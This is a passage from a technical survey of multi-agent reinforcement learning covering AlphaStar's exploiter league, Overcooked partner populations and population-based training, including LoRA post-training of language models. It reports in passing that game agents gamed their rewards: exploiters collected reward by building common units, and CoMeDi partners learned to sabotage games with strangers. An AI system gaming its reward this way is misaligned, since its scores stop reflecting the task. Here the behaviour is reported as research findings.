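AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players.

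The ratings measure how well AlphaStar did against opponents who didn't know they were facing it. It played under anonymous accounts, and the service picked its opponents, so people had little chance to study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version and then won one, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

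The published recordings show at least one such weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds cannons near the opponent's base early in the game. They attribute this to poor scouting, as AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing. The cannon rush was also one of the human strategies in AlphaStar's own tests, so improving against that set of strategies as a whole evidently did not ensure a reliable defence against each of them.

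### Keeping the exploiters effective

Other developers found the league hard to reproduce on a smaller scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. The system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained on them at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days the whole league had settled on a narrow range of strategies. In response, the developers reset exploiters to several imitation networks, each based on different human games, and added hand-written rules to help the main agent explore.

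Huang and colleagues saw a related problem when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league themselves. Late in training, its exploiters could no longer find weaknesses in the main agent. They suspected that the main agent had become too strong for an exploiter to beat by searching freely through all possible strategies. Their system, ROA-Star, therefore gave some exploiters a particular strategy to pursue until the next reset:

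- Exploitative exploiters start from the main agent's current network and practise one of the strategies with which it wins most often. They look for flaws in how it controls its units.
- Explorative exploiters start from the imitation network and practise a strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. They look for plans that the main agent has neglected.

A simple reward for resembling the target strategy didn't work for the explorative exploiters, because an agent could collect most of the reward by building the common units on the strategy's list and leaving out the unusual ones that made it work. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded correct items only up to the first mistake, and trained the agent directly on the item it had got wrong.

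ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and earned a reward for scouting that improved the predictions. After ten days of training with equal computing resources, the main agents from ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar each played against every player in the two leagues. ROA-Star's average win rate was 84.1%, compared with 70.2% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The difference was far larger in the worst case, where ROA-Star won 44% of its games against its most difficult opponent and the rebuilt AlphaStar won 1%.

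Part of that difference comes from the choice of opponents. ROA-Star had trained against its own exploiters, the strongest attackers in the test, while the rebuilt AlphaStar had never faced them. Still, late in training, exploiters with a goal kept producing opponents that could match the main agent after exploiters without one had stopped, so it is hard to treat the decline of the original exploiters as proof that the main agents had become robust.

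Huang and colleagues also ran a test that Battle.net could not provide. They encouraged three professional players to look for weaknesses in ROA-Star and had each of them play it 20 times. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually. But ROA-Star was ahead of all three players early on, so in the two series that ended 10–10 it must have lost more than half of the remaining games. Professionals learned to do better against it within 20 games, but the series were too short to show where its win rate would have settled.

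Some recent projects use a league without exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races its own past versions 75% of the time and opponents drawn from 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of the 20 learned only to drive fast laps, ignoring other racers, so they behave in ways that self-play alone would be unlikely to produce. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses prioritized sampling to choose opponents from one strong existing agent and snapshots of the learner, and adds games against scripted programs. These arrangements need much less compute than AlphaStar's and guard against forgetting, but none of the stored opponents has trained to find the learner's current weaknesses.

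### Attacking the finished policy

A more demanding test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new exploiter against it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *FightLadder*, using the fighting game *Street Fighter II* with both players controlling Ryu. They trained agents with a league, PSRO, fictitious self-play and several simpler methods. The population methods started from a policy that had practised against the game's hardest built-in opponent. For each method, they took the policies with the highest Elo and trained an exploiter against them until it stopped improving. Each cell in the table gives two figures, the first for policies that play on the left of the screen and the second for those on the right.

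| Training | Steps (millions) | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The new exploiters won at least 88% of their games against every policy. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. Li and colleagues note that the league and PSRO were less exploitable than the policy trained only against the built-in opponent, but the difference was only a few percentage points. Two agents trained against each other were about as hard to exploit as the league, with less than a tenth of the training. The league's clear lead in Elo on the left side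 was therefore almost no indication of how it would fare against a dedicated attacker.

These results show that a population of past opponents and exploiters is not enough to produce a robust policy. They don't show how exploitable AlphaStar was, because Li and colleagues worked with a single server and no recordings of human play, and even the built-in opponents beat most of their trained agents. A larger league might have done better.

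League training has reduced exploitation much more in a simpler game. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) uses a game in which six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the resource or yields. A single claimant gets all of it. If several agents claim, part of it is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims, it goes to the agent that has received least. Fair agents that take turns are easy to exploit, because a defector that always claims can take everything. Agents can deter this by also claiming when they notice a defector, though this wastes some of the resource.

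Savcı trained the fair agents against a growing pool of past defectors, then froze them and trained a new defector against them. The new defector took 1.2 to 1.5 times its fair share, depending on how much a contested claim wasted. When the agents had trained only against a fixed defector that always claimed, it took 1.9 to 2.2 times its fair share. Training against one defector that kept learning, or against four, worked about as well as the league in the two settings where Savcı compared them, so the agents needed an opponent that could adapt but not a stored pool of past ones.

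Savcı's results also show how a trained exploiter can make a policy look safer than it is. The new defector learned that early claims led the others to contest the resource, so it mostly waited until the last quarter of the game. A script that claimed at every step did better. When a contested claim wasted 90% of the resource, the trained defector took 20% of the total, or 1.2 times its fair share, while the script took about 65%, or 3.9 times.

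## Cooking with strangers: populations of training partners

AlphaStar's exploiters trained to make the main agent lose. In a cooperative game both players share one score, but an agent can still fail just because its partner does the same job in a different way. Researchers usually study this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks walk around a small grid, put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to a counter. Each delivery earns a shared reward.

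*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse when paired with a network that imitated human players.

### Private conventions

A kitchen called Coordination Ring poses the same problem as the two drivers' choice of a side of the road. The cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions. An agent could also watch its partner first and then follow, which costs a little time. With made-up scores, the choice looks like this:

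| Agent | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |
| Watch, then follow | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent trains only with a partner that always walks clockwise, watching the partner first just lowers the agent's score, so training eliminates the habit of watching. If a share p of its training partners walk clockwise and the rest walk counterclockwise, always walking clockwise scores p on average, and always walking counterclockwise scores 1 − p. Watching first scores 0.9, so it is the best choice when p is between 10% and 90%.

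Some failures with new partners happen because an agent meets situations it never saw in training, even though no conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered light comes on, and whether its number is odd or even reveals the animal. Bob could always use the number to guess correctly, whichever button Alice pressed. But if he has trained with only one Alice, he knows only the lights she tends to use, and he fails with an Alice who prefers other buttons.

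Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind. They trained ten agents by self-play in each of five kitchens and paired them with one another. They also trained ten agents whose self-play games started from situations that had come up in games between different agents. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with other agents | Varied starts, with other agents |
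|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Training in unfamiliar situations removed most of the loss, even though no agent trained with another. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states. Conventions probably still matter in Coordination Ring, where the agents with varied starts scored 269 with themselves and 198 with others. The method also needed a population, but only to supply situations.

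### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained with a population more directly. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play. They differ only in their random seeds, so they may settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earns about half of the final reward, and the final version.
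3. Freeze all 96 versions.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96, updating only the new agent.

Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them. The early versions require no extra training, since training the final versions produces them anyway.

These early versions were essential. When paired with a network that imitated people, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 without the early versions. Reducing the number of self-play agents did less harm. Four agents in three versions each gave an average of 8.4, so twelve partners of varied skill were far more useful than 32 experts. The average levelled off at around 32 agents.

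Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained by ordinary self-play, alongside a group of other learning agents, or with a model that imitated human players. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over each alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with the human-imitating model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

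The recorded games suggest why. People stood still for much of the time, which an agent trained only with experts would rarely have seen. Most of the other agents also kept to one of the two pots, while people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

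*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives further evidence that imperfect partners are useful. In games with 40 people, agents trained with varied, deliberately suboptimal partners scored higher and had fewer collisions per delivery than the alternatives.

Varying training partners by random seed and including their early versions still leaves out some differences that matter to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. All the self-play partners therefore make onion soup, and an agent trained with them ruins the plans of a person who wants to make tomato soup.

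Rare conventions are also a problem. If one self-play run in 20 settles on walking anticlockwise, there is a 19% chance (0.95³²) that none of 32 runs will do so. Even if three of the 32 partners walk anticlockwise, always walking clockwise averages 29/32, or 0.906, using the scores in the table above, while watching averages 0.9. An agent trained to maximise its average score would therefore ignore those three partners.

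### Rewarding partners for being different

Developers can instead reward each new partner for differing from the earlier ones. The simplest reward compares the partners' actions, but it can count two cooks as different just because they take different routes to the same pot. Those cooks do the same job, and an agent that works well with one will usually work well with the other.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure difference by incompatibility. Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time, and each new partner π maximizes

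J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × M(π, π*)

Here J is the average score of a pair, and π* is the earlier partner that works best with π. The first term rewards π for playing well with itself, and the second penalizes it for playing well with π*.

With only these two terms, a partner can learn to sabotage games with strangers. Suppose it begins by putting a plate in an odd place. Its own copy picks up the plate, and the two then cooperate. If nobody touches the plate, the partner treats the other player as a stranger and stops working. It gets the full reward for being different, even if it cooks the same way as everyone else. An agent that trains with it learns to respond to a signal that no human cook would give.

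The term M makes such signals unreliable. Each game used to compute M starts with a random mixture of moves from self-play and from play with π*, then switches to pure self-play at a random moment. Only the score after the switch counts. The plate may now be untouched even though the rest of the game is self-play, so sabotage would lower the agent's own score.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With β = 0, a player deliberately stepped off in 16% of games between different partners. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and the new partner played perfectly with itself. With β = 1, the new partner followed exactly the same path as the first in 24% of games, so too much protection against sabotage made the partners less varied.

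Twenty-five people also played in Coordination Ring. An agent trained with CoMeDi partners averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for β = 0, 2.24 for the reward that compares actions, and 2.08 for self-play. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25.

But CoMeDi doesn't always prevent sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, ran it in Cramped Room, where its partners scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other. The second score was low because the partners had learned to stand in front of the plates whenever they met a stranger, so the gap isn't evidence of useful diversity.

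Lauffer and colleagues propose requiring every partner's policy to be a best response to some possible teammate. In the Coordination Ring example, walking anticlockwise is allowed because it is a best response to an anticlockwise walker. Blocking the plates is never a best response, because it lowers the score whatever the other cook does. They enforce the rule by training each partner only to score well with a special teammate, which learns to steer that partner toward being incompatible with the others. In Cramped Room, partners trained this way scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, so the kitchen seems to allow little real variety in how partners play.

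Even there, a self-play agent depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other. When Lauffer and colleagues paired it with a partner trained to follow the best-response rule but move anticlockwise, its score fell from 240 to 4.6. Pairing agents from separate training runs can miss this kind of weakness if all the runs happen to learn the same direction. The high Cramped Room scores in the earlier table are therefore weak evidence that those agents could work with any sensible partner.

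### One partner in many kitchens

If unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, varying the kitchen might help as much as varying the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. This resembles training walking robots on generated terrains, but the researchers aimed to prepare agents for new partners as well as new places.

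The first test was a small game in which two agents have to enter different green squares. In a fixed layout, self-play agents settle on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". When the squares and starting positions change in every game, "up" no longer identifies a square. Agents trained on these changing layouts scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 of a perfect partner. One likely reason is that each agent usually has a nearer square in a random layout, so both can see who should go where.

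Jha and colleagues trained agents with each method for three billion steps in Overcooked. Their agents trained in varied kitchens that excluded the five standard ones, while the rival agents trained in the same kitchen where they were tested. The agents trained in varied kitchens still scored higher with new partners than those trained with Fictitious Co-Play, which scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

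Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half for Coordination Ring and half for Counter Circuit. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than agents trained with a method called E3T. Participants still rated the varied-kitchen agents as better partners than either, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned general habits such as getting out of the way.

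E3T doesn't use a population of partners either. It is a form of self-play that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. The two best approaches in this study therefore both trained with a single partner, one in varied kitchens and the other with random actions. This is evidence against the particular population used in Fictitious Co-Play, but a better population might still help.

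Jha and colleagues' first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety added E3T's noisy partners to the varied kitchens, which cut the average score in the five standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute the drop to noisier training, which would probably need larger networks and more time.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, succeeded with a different combination. They trained partners by self-play across many kitchens, saved versions of them from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent with all of these versions, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi or the method of Jha and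 colleagues, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with new partners, so the task accounts for part of the gain.

The benefit of varied partners is clearer in a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at either of two goals whose positions change from game to game. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play in varied layouts coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Moving the goals probably fails to remove the conventions because a rule such as "meet at the goal further left" works in almost every layout.

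### PopGen

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide how the partners should differ. The model writes many short descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, then selects the best and turns each into a Python program. A second model checks recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described, and the first model revises the code if it doesn't. The agent then trains with these programs, more often with the ones it plays badly with, which makes it harder for the agent to ignore a rare type of partner.

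The researchers tested agents with hand-scripted partners. The table gives average rewards in Overcooked, including points for intermediate steps.

| Test partner | PopGen | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only puts onions in the pot | 36 | 12 | 11 |
| Fills and starts the pot, never serves | 341 | 150 | 81 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 112 |

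PopGen had the highest average, but only because of its results with a single partner. CoMeDi did much better with the two partners that serve. PopGen's advantage was clearer in two of the three other games, which involved collecting food and hunting prey.

Fictitious Co-Play got its zeros because its training partners spent most of their time fetching onions and putting them in the pot, so the agent never learned to do this and was useless to a partner who only served. However, this was a weak version of the method, with four self-play agents instead of 32, and those agents almost never served soup even when paired with copies of themselves.

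Teiletche and colleagues also tested how many different partners an agent needs. They kept the training pool at eight partners but filled it with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct programs, so that the amount of training stayed the same. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose markedly, to an average of up to 39. Adding the fourth raised the overall average by 34%, and further partners added little.

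Results probably levelled off at four because this kitchen has only a few separate jobs and the test used only four partners. A more complex task could need many more. Still, four is far fewer than the 32 seeds at which Fictitious Co-Play levelled off, as one would expect if randomly seeded agents often duplicate one another.

Asking for more variety made the descriptions somewhat worse. A language model graded their quality out of 15, based on realism, relevance and specificity, and the researchers measured variety by the average distance between text embeddings. Descriptions written independently scored 14.45 for quality and 0.446 for variety, while PopGen's scored 12.74 and 0.728. This comparison covered only the descriptions, so it doesn't show how much quality a population can lose before the agents trained with it perform worse.

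Even with a good description, the resulting partner can also fail to behave as described. PopGen's programs matched their descriptions in 66% of the games checked. When the language model instead wrote a reward function and reinforcement learning produced the partner, the match rate was 43%, and agents trained with those partners did worse in all four games. PopGen's tests used only scripted partners, so it is unknown how well the method prepares agents to play with people.

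### When varied partners help

Varied training partners can help only if agents trained with fixed partners do worse with unfamiliar ones. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) studied teams in which observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. They trained some agents with fixed teammates and others with teammates that rotated among three learning algorithms. When paired with an unfamiliar teammate trained by a fourth algorithm, the agents trained with fixed teammates averaged 129 and those trained with rotating teammates averaged 175. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the difference is not significant and that training with fixed teammates, the simpler method, was already general enough.

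The evidence for no effect is weak because it rests on overlapping standard deviations of 154 and 180, which measure how much single games vary, not how uncertain the averages are. If the games were independent, a little over 100 per method would make a difference of this size statistically significant. A more informative result is that the agents with fixed teammates averaged 125 with their usual teammates and did no worse with a new one, so there was no visible failure for variety to correct. Three learning algorithms may also produce teammates that behave much alike.

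Partners also have to differ in ways that change what the agent should do. The agent always needs to adapt to a partner who won't fetch onions, but rarely to one who takes a different route to the same pot. The skill levels in Fictitious Co-Play meet this requirement because a slow or motionless partner leaves more of the work to the agent. If partners differ only in ways that create unfamiliar situations, varying the starting positions or kitchens instead may achieve the same result with fewer resources.

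Finally, the agent must be able to work out what kind of partner it has. It can see within seconds which way a partner walks, but it cannot learn a private code that quickly. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make. In two of them, the other cook has to learn the recipe from its partner's signals and from whether deliveries succeed. Self-play agents scored 145 and 194 in these two kitchens when paired with themselves, but below zero with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play scored only 6 and 23 with agents from other runs, although its population was small.

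Suppose half of all partners put an onion on the counter to ask for one soup, and the other half use the same signal to ask for the other soup. An agent meeting a new partner can't tell what the onion means until a delivery succeeds or fails. Training with both kinds of partner prevents the agent from relying on one fixed code, but to do well it must also learn to guess, check the result and remember the answer for the rest of the game.

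## Population-based training, from video games to language models

The populations of cooks supplied partners for a separate agent. In population-based training, the members may never interact. Each learns the task by itself, and the population is used to tune the hyperparameters, because reinforcement learning often fails when they are slightly wrong. Without this method, a developer can try many settings in parallel, which uses most of the computation on poor ones, or try them one after another, which takes many times as long.

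Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two approaches. For reinforcement learning, one version works as follows:

1. Start 10 to 80 learners with random weights and random hyperparameters.
2. Train each one separately for a few million steps.
3. Score each learner by its recent rewards.
4. If a learner is in the bottom 20%, give it the weights and hyperparameters of a random learner from the top 20%.
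5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and return to step 2.

No learner restarts from scratch. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) points out that the total computation is therefore that of one ordinary run multiplied by the population size, and that the result is a trained model and a schedule of hyperparameters rather than a single best setting.

The baseline was random search, in which the same number of learners train with random settings and never copy one another. Population-based training raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level on 15 three-dimensional levels, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. On the three-dimensional levels, copying both the weights and the hyperparameters helped more than copying either alone. Changing the hyperparameters during training also mattered, since training with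 the final values from the start did worse.

### A schedule, and the cost of impatience

A model with two weights shows where the schedule comes from. Both weights should be zero, and the model's error is the sum of their average squares. The first weight is easy to learn, but its updates are noisy. The second has no noise but learns 50 times more slowly. With learning rate η, each update changes the two parts of the error as follows:

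noisy part: new error = (1 − η)² × old error + η²

slow part: new error = (1 − 0.02η)² × old error

The noisy part starts at 100 and the slow part at 1. One learner uses a rate of 0.5 and the other uses 0.1. At each comparison, the worse learner copies the better one's weights and tries the rate the better one isn't using.

| Training | Error after 20 updates | Error after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
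| Rate 0.5 throughout | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Rate 0.1 throughout | 2.45 | 0.72 |
| Two learners, comparison every 5 updates | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Two learners, comparison every 50 updates | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Rate 0.5 for 80 updates, then 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With a comparison every five updates, the better learner after 20 updates has trained at 0.5 for the first five and at 0.1 since then. This schedule beats both fixed rates at that point, but by update 100 it has fallen behind a constant rate of 0.5. Lowering the rate removes noise almost immediately, while a high rate takes many updates to improve the slow part. The learner at 0.1 therefore wins every comparison after the first, and the slow part hardly improves. With 50 updates between comparisons, the benefit of the high rate has time to appear.

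Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method was greedy in this sense. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) adds that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it, and that population-based training can do worse than these schedules as a result.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on five simulated robots. Each population had 32 learners, which were compared every million steps. The table gives the best learner's score, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

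| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Population, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Population, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, the population was level or ahead on every robot except Humanoid. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five, and on Walker2D it had barely improved since then. A developer who compared the methods only at 50 million steps would have chosen the wrong one for a long run.

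Falling learning rates were only one cause. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the hyperparameters and let the learners copy only weights, the population still sometimes did worse than 32 learners that never copied, because repeated copying had filled it with near-identical members stuck in the same place. On Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, though, copying weights alone helped by spreading the results of lucky runs.

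Their remedy divides the 32 learners into four groups that make comparisons every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A learner in a faster group can copy the weights and hyperparameters of a better-performing learner in a slower group. A learner in a slower group can copy only weights from a faster one, so that settings chosen for quick gains don't spread to the slow groups. This version had the highest score on all five robots at both points, including 9,545 on Walker2D after a billion steps.

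### Fast learning and slow selection

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analysed the extreme case where learning is much faster than selection. In their model, a very large number of learners improve their weights by noisy gradient steps. Occasionally, a copy of one learner, with slightly altered hyperparameters, replaces another. A learner's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(F), where F is its fitness.

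If learning is fast enough, the weights settle into a stable distribution that depends only on the hyperparameters h. Selection then acts on h alone, through an effective fitness:

F̄(h) = ln(average of exp(F(θ, h)) over the weights θ that training with h produces)

When selection is weak and mutations are small, the share ρ(h) of learners with setting h changes at the rate

ρ(h) × (F̄(h) − population average of F̄) + (σ²/2) × ρ″(h)

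The first term is the replicator equation in continuous time. The second describes how mutations of size σ spread the population over neighbouring settings. Borghi and colleagues prove that the average setting moves toward the best one at an exponential rate if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough.

The effective fitness favours settings with variable results. Suppose one setting always produces a fitness of 2 and another produces 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both average 2, but the effective fitness of the second is ln((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 3.3. Selection would spread the second setting even though half of its learners fail. This suits a developer who will keep only the best model, but not one who wants a setting that works reliably in future runs.

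The theory leaves out two things that matter in practice. It can't describe the impatience problem, because it assumes that learning has settled before selection acts. It also gives copied weights no lasting value, because in the theory they soon drift into the same distribution wherever they started. But in a two-learner example from Jaderberg and colleagues (2017), most of the improvement came from copying weights.

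### Capture the Flag and robot hands

DeepMind's best-known early use of the method was to train agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams explore a randomly generated map and try to take each other's flag. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents that saw only the screen and their game points. The agents played with and against others of similar skill from the same population.

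A win or loss after five minutes gives little information about the thousands of actions that led to it. Each agent therefore learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Selection favored agents with a higher chance of winning, so rewards that led to wins spread through the population. Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, and agents with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving below the level of strong human players.

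Unlike most work on population-based training, this study tested how the trained agents performed when conditions changed. On maps that neither side had seen, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. The agents could also play alongside unfamiliar human teammates. In a separate test, two professional game testers still won only 25% of games and drew 6% after practising for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents.

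The testers could look for weaknesses in the agents, which AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had little chance to do. But two people in twelve hours can try far fewer strategies than an algorithm trained to win. The agents also reacted to a new opponent faster than people did (258 milliseconds, compared with 559) and hit with more of their shots (80%, compared with 48%). They still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. The random maps and varied teammates probably contributed much of the agents' robustness, but the tests of the finished agents don't separate that contribution from the effect of copying and mutation.

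*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands. The arms had to pick up objects, throw them into a container, or turn them to a required position. Learners in the top 30% continued unchanged, the middle 40% kept their weights but changed some hyperparameters, and the bottom 30% became altered copies of the top group. The hyperparameters included the rewards for reaching, lifting and moving the object. To keep the population varied, *DexPBT* allowed no copying or mutation during the first 200 million steps.

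Eight learners that copied one another did better on every task than the best of eight independent learners, using the same total computation. On three tasks, only the population made real progress. With one arm, for example, no independent learner could turn objects to within a centimetre of the target. The best agent from a population of 32, trained for twice as long, reached more than 42 successes in a row out of a possible 50. It sometimes put the object down, turned it on the table and picked it up again, which was slower but reduced the risk of dropping it.

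All of this happened in simulation. Petrenko and colleagues warn that the policies drove the robots so close to their limits that the same policies could damage real equipment.

### Eight language models that copy one another

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its answer with the correct one. A correct attempt typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training can collapse if the hyperparameters are wrong.

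Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University applied population-based training to this problem in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). They trained eight copies of the same model in parallel for 66 to 90 hours each, using a model with 4 or 9 billion weights depending on the task. For each copy, they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original model.

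To judge these learners fairly, Xu and colleagues compare each one with its peers' most recent results from the same or less running time. Comparing the latest versions would favour learners that had used more computation. Changing hyperparameters can also make a training step much slower, so comparing learners after the same number of steps would favour settings that make each step slow.

Only the two lowest of the eight learners can change at any comparison. What happens to them depends on how far they are behind the best:

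| Gap to the best score | Action |
|---|---|
| At most 2% of the best score, or a tenth of the standard deviation if larger | Keep the learner as it is |
| Between the two limits | Perturb: keep the weights, change some hyperparameters |
| More than 5% of the best score, or one standard deviation if larger | Replace: copy a better learner, then change some hyperparameters |

If the best accuracy is 78% and the standard deviation is below 3.9 points, the limits are 1.56 and 3.9 points. A low-ranked learner at 77% continues unchanged, one at 75% gets new hyperparameters, and one at 70% becomes a copy. These limits keep small differences from triggering a replacement. Comparisons on the puzzle task used two attempts at each of 229 problems, so luck alone could shift a score near 78% by up to about two points.

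A replaced learner copies its weights from either a random top-three learner or an earlier version that scored at least as well as the current best. It takes each hyperparameter from the same source or keeps its own old value, with equal probability. Each hyperparameter then has a 20% chance of mutating, usually by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.

The main tests used Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles such as sudoku and Minesweeper. Training started from either carefully tuned hyperparameters or a plausible but poor set, with twice the learning rate and smaller batches, among other changes. The table gives accuracy on 998 held-out puzzles over the last fifth of training. "Best" is the learner that scored highest on the separate problems used for comparisons, the one a developer would normally choose.

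| Method | Tuned settings, average | Tuned settings, best | Poor settings, average | Poor settings, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent learners | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Population without mutation | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With tuned settings, the population raised the average but hardly changed the best learner. Copying improves the weaker learners, which is little use to a developer who will deploy only one model. With poor settings, every learner improved a lot. Copying alone prevented most of the collapse, presumably because a failing learner could restart from one that was still doing well. Mutation added another six points by moving the population away from the poor settings.

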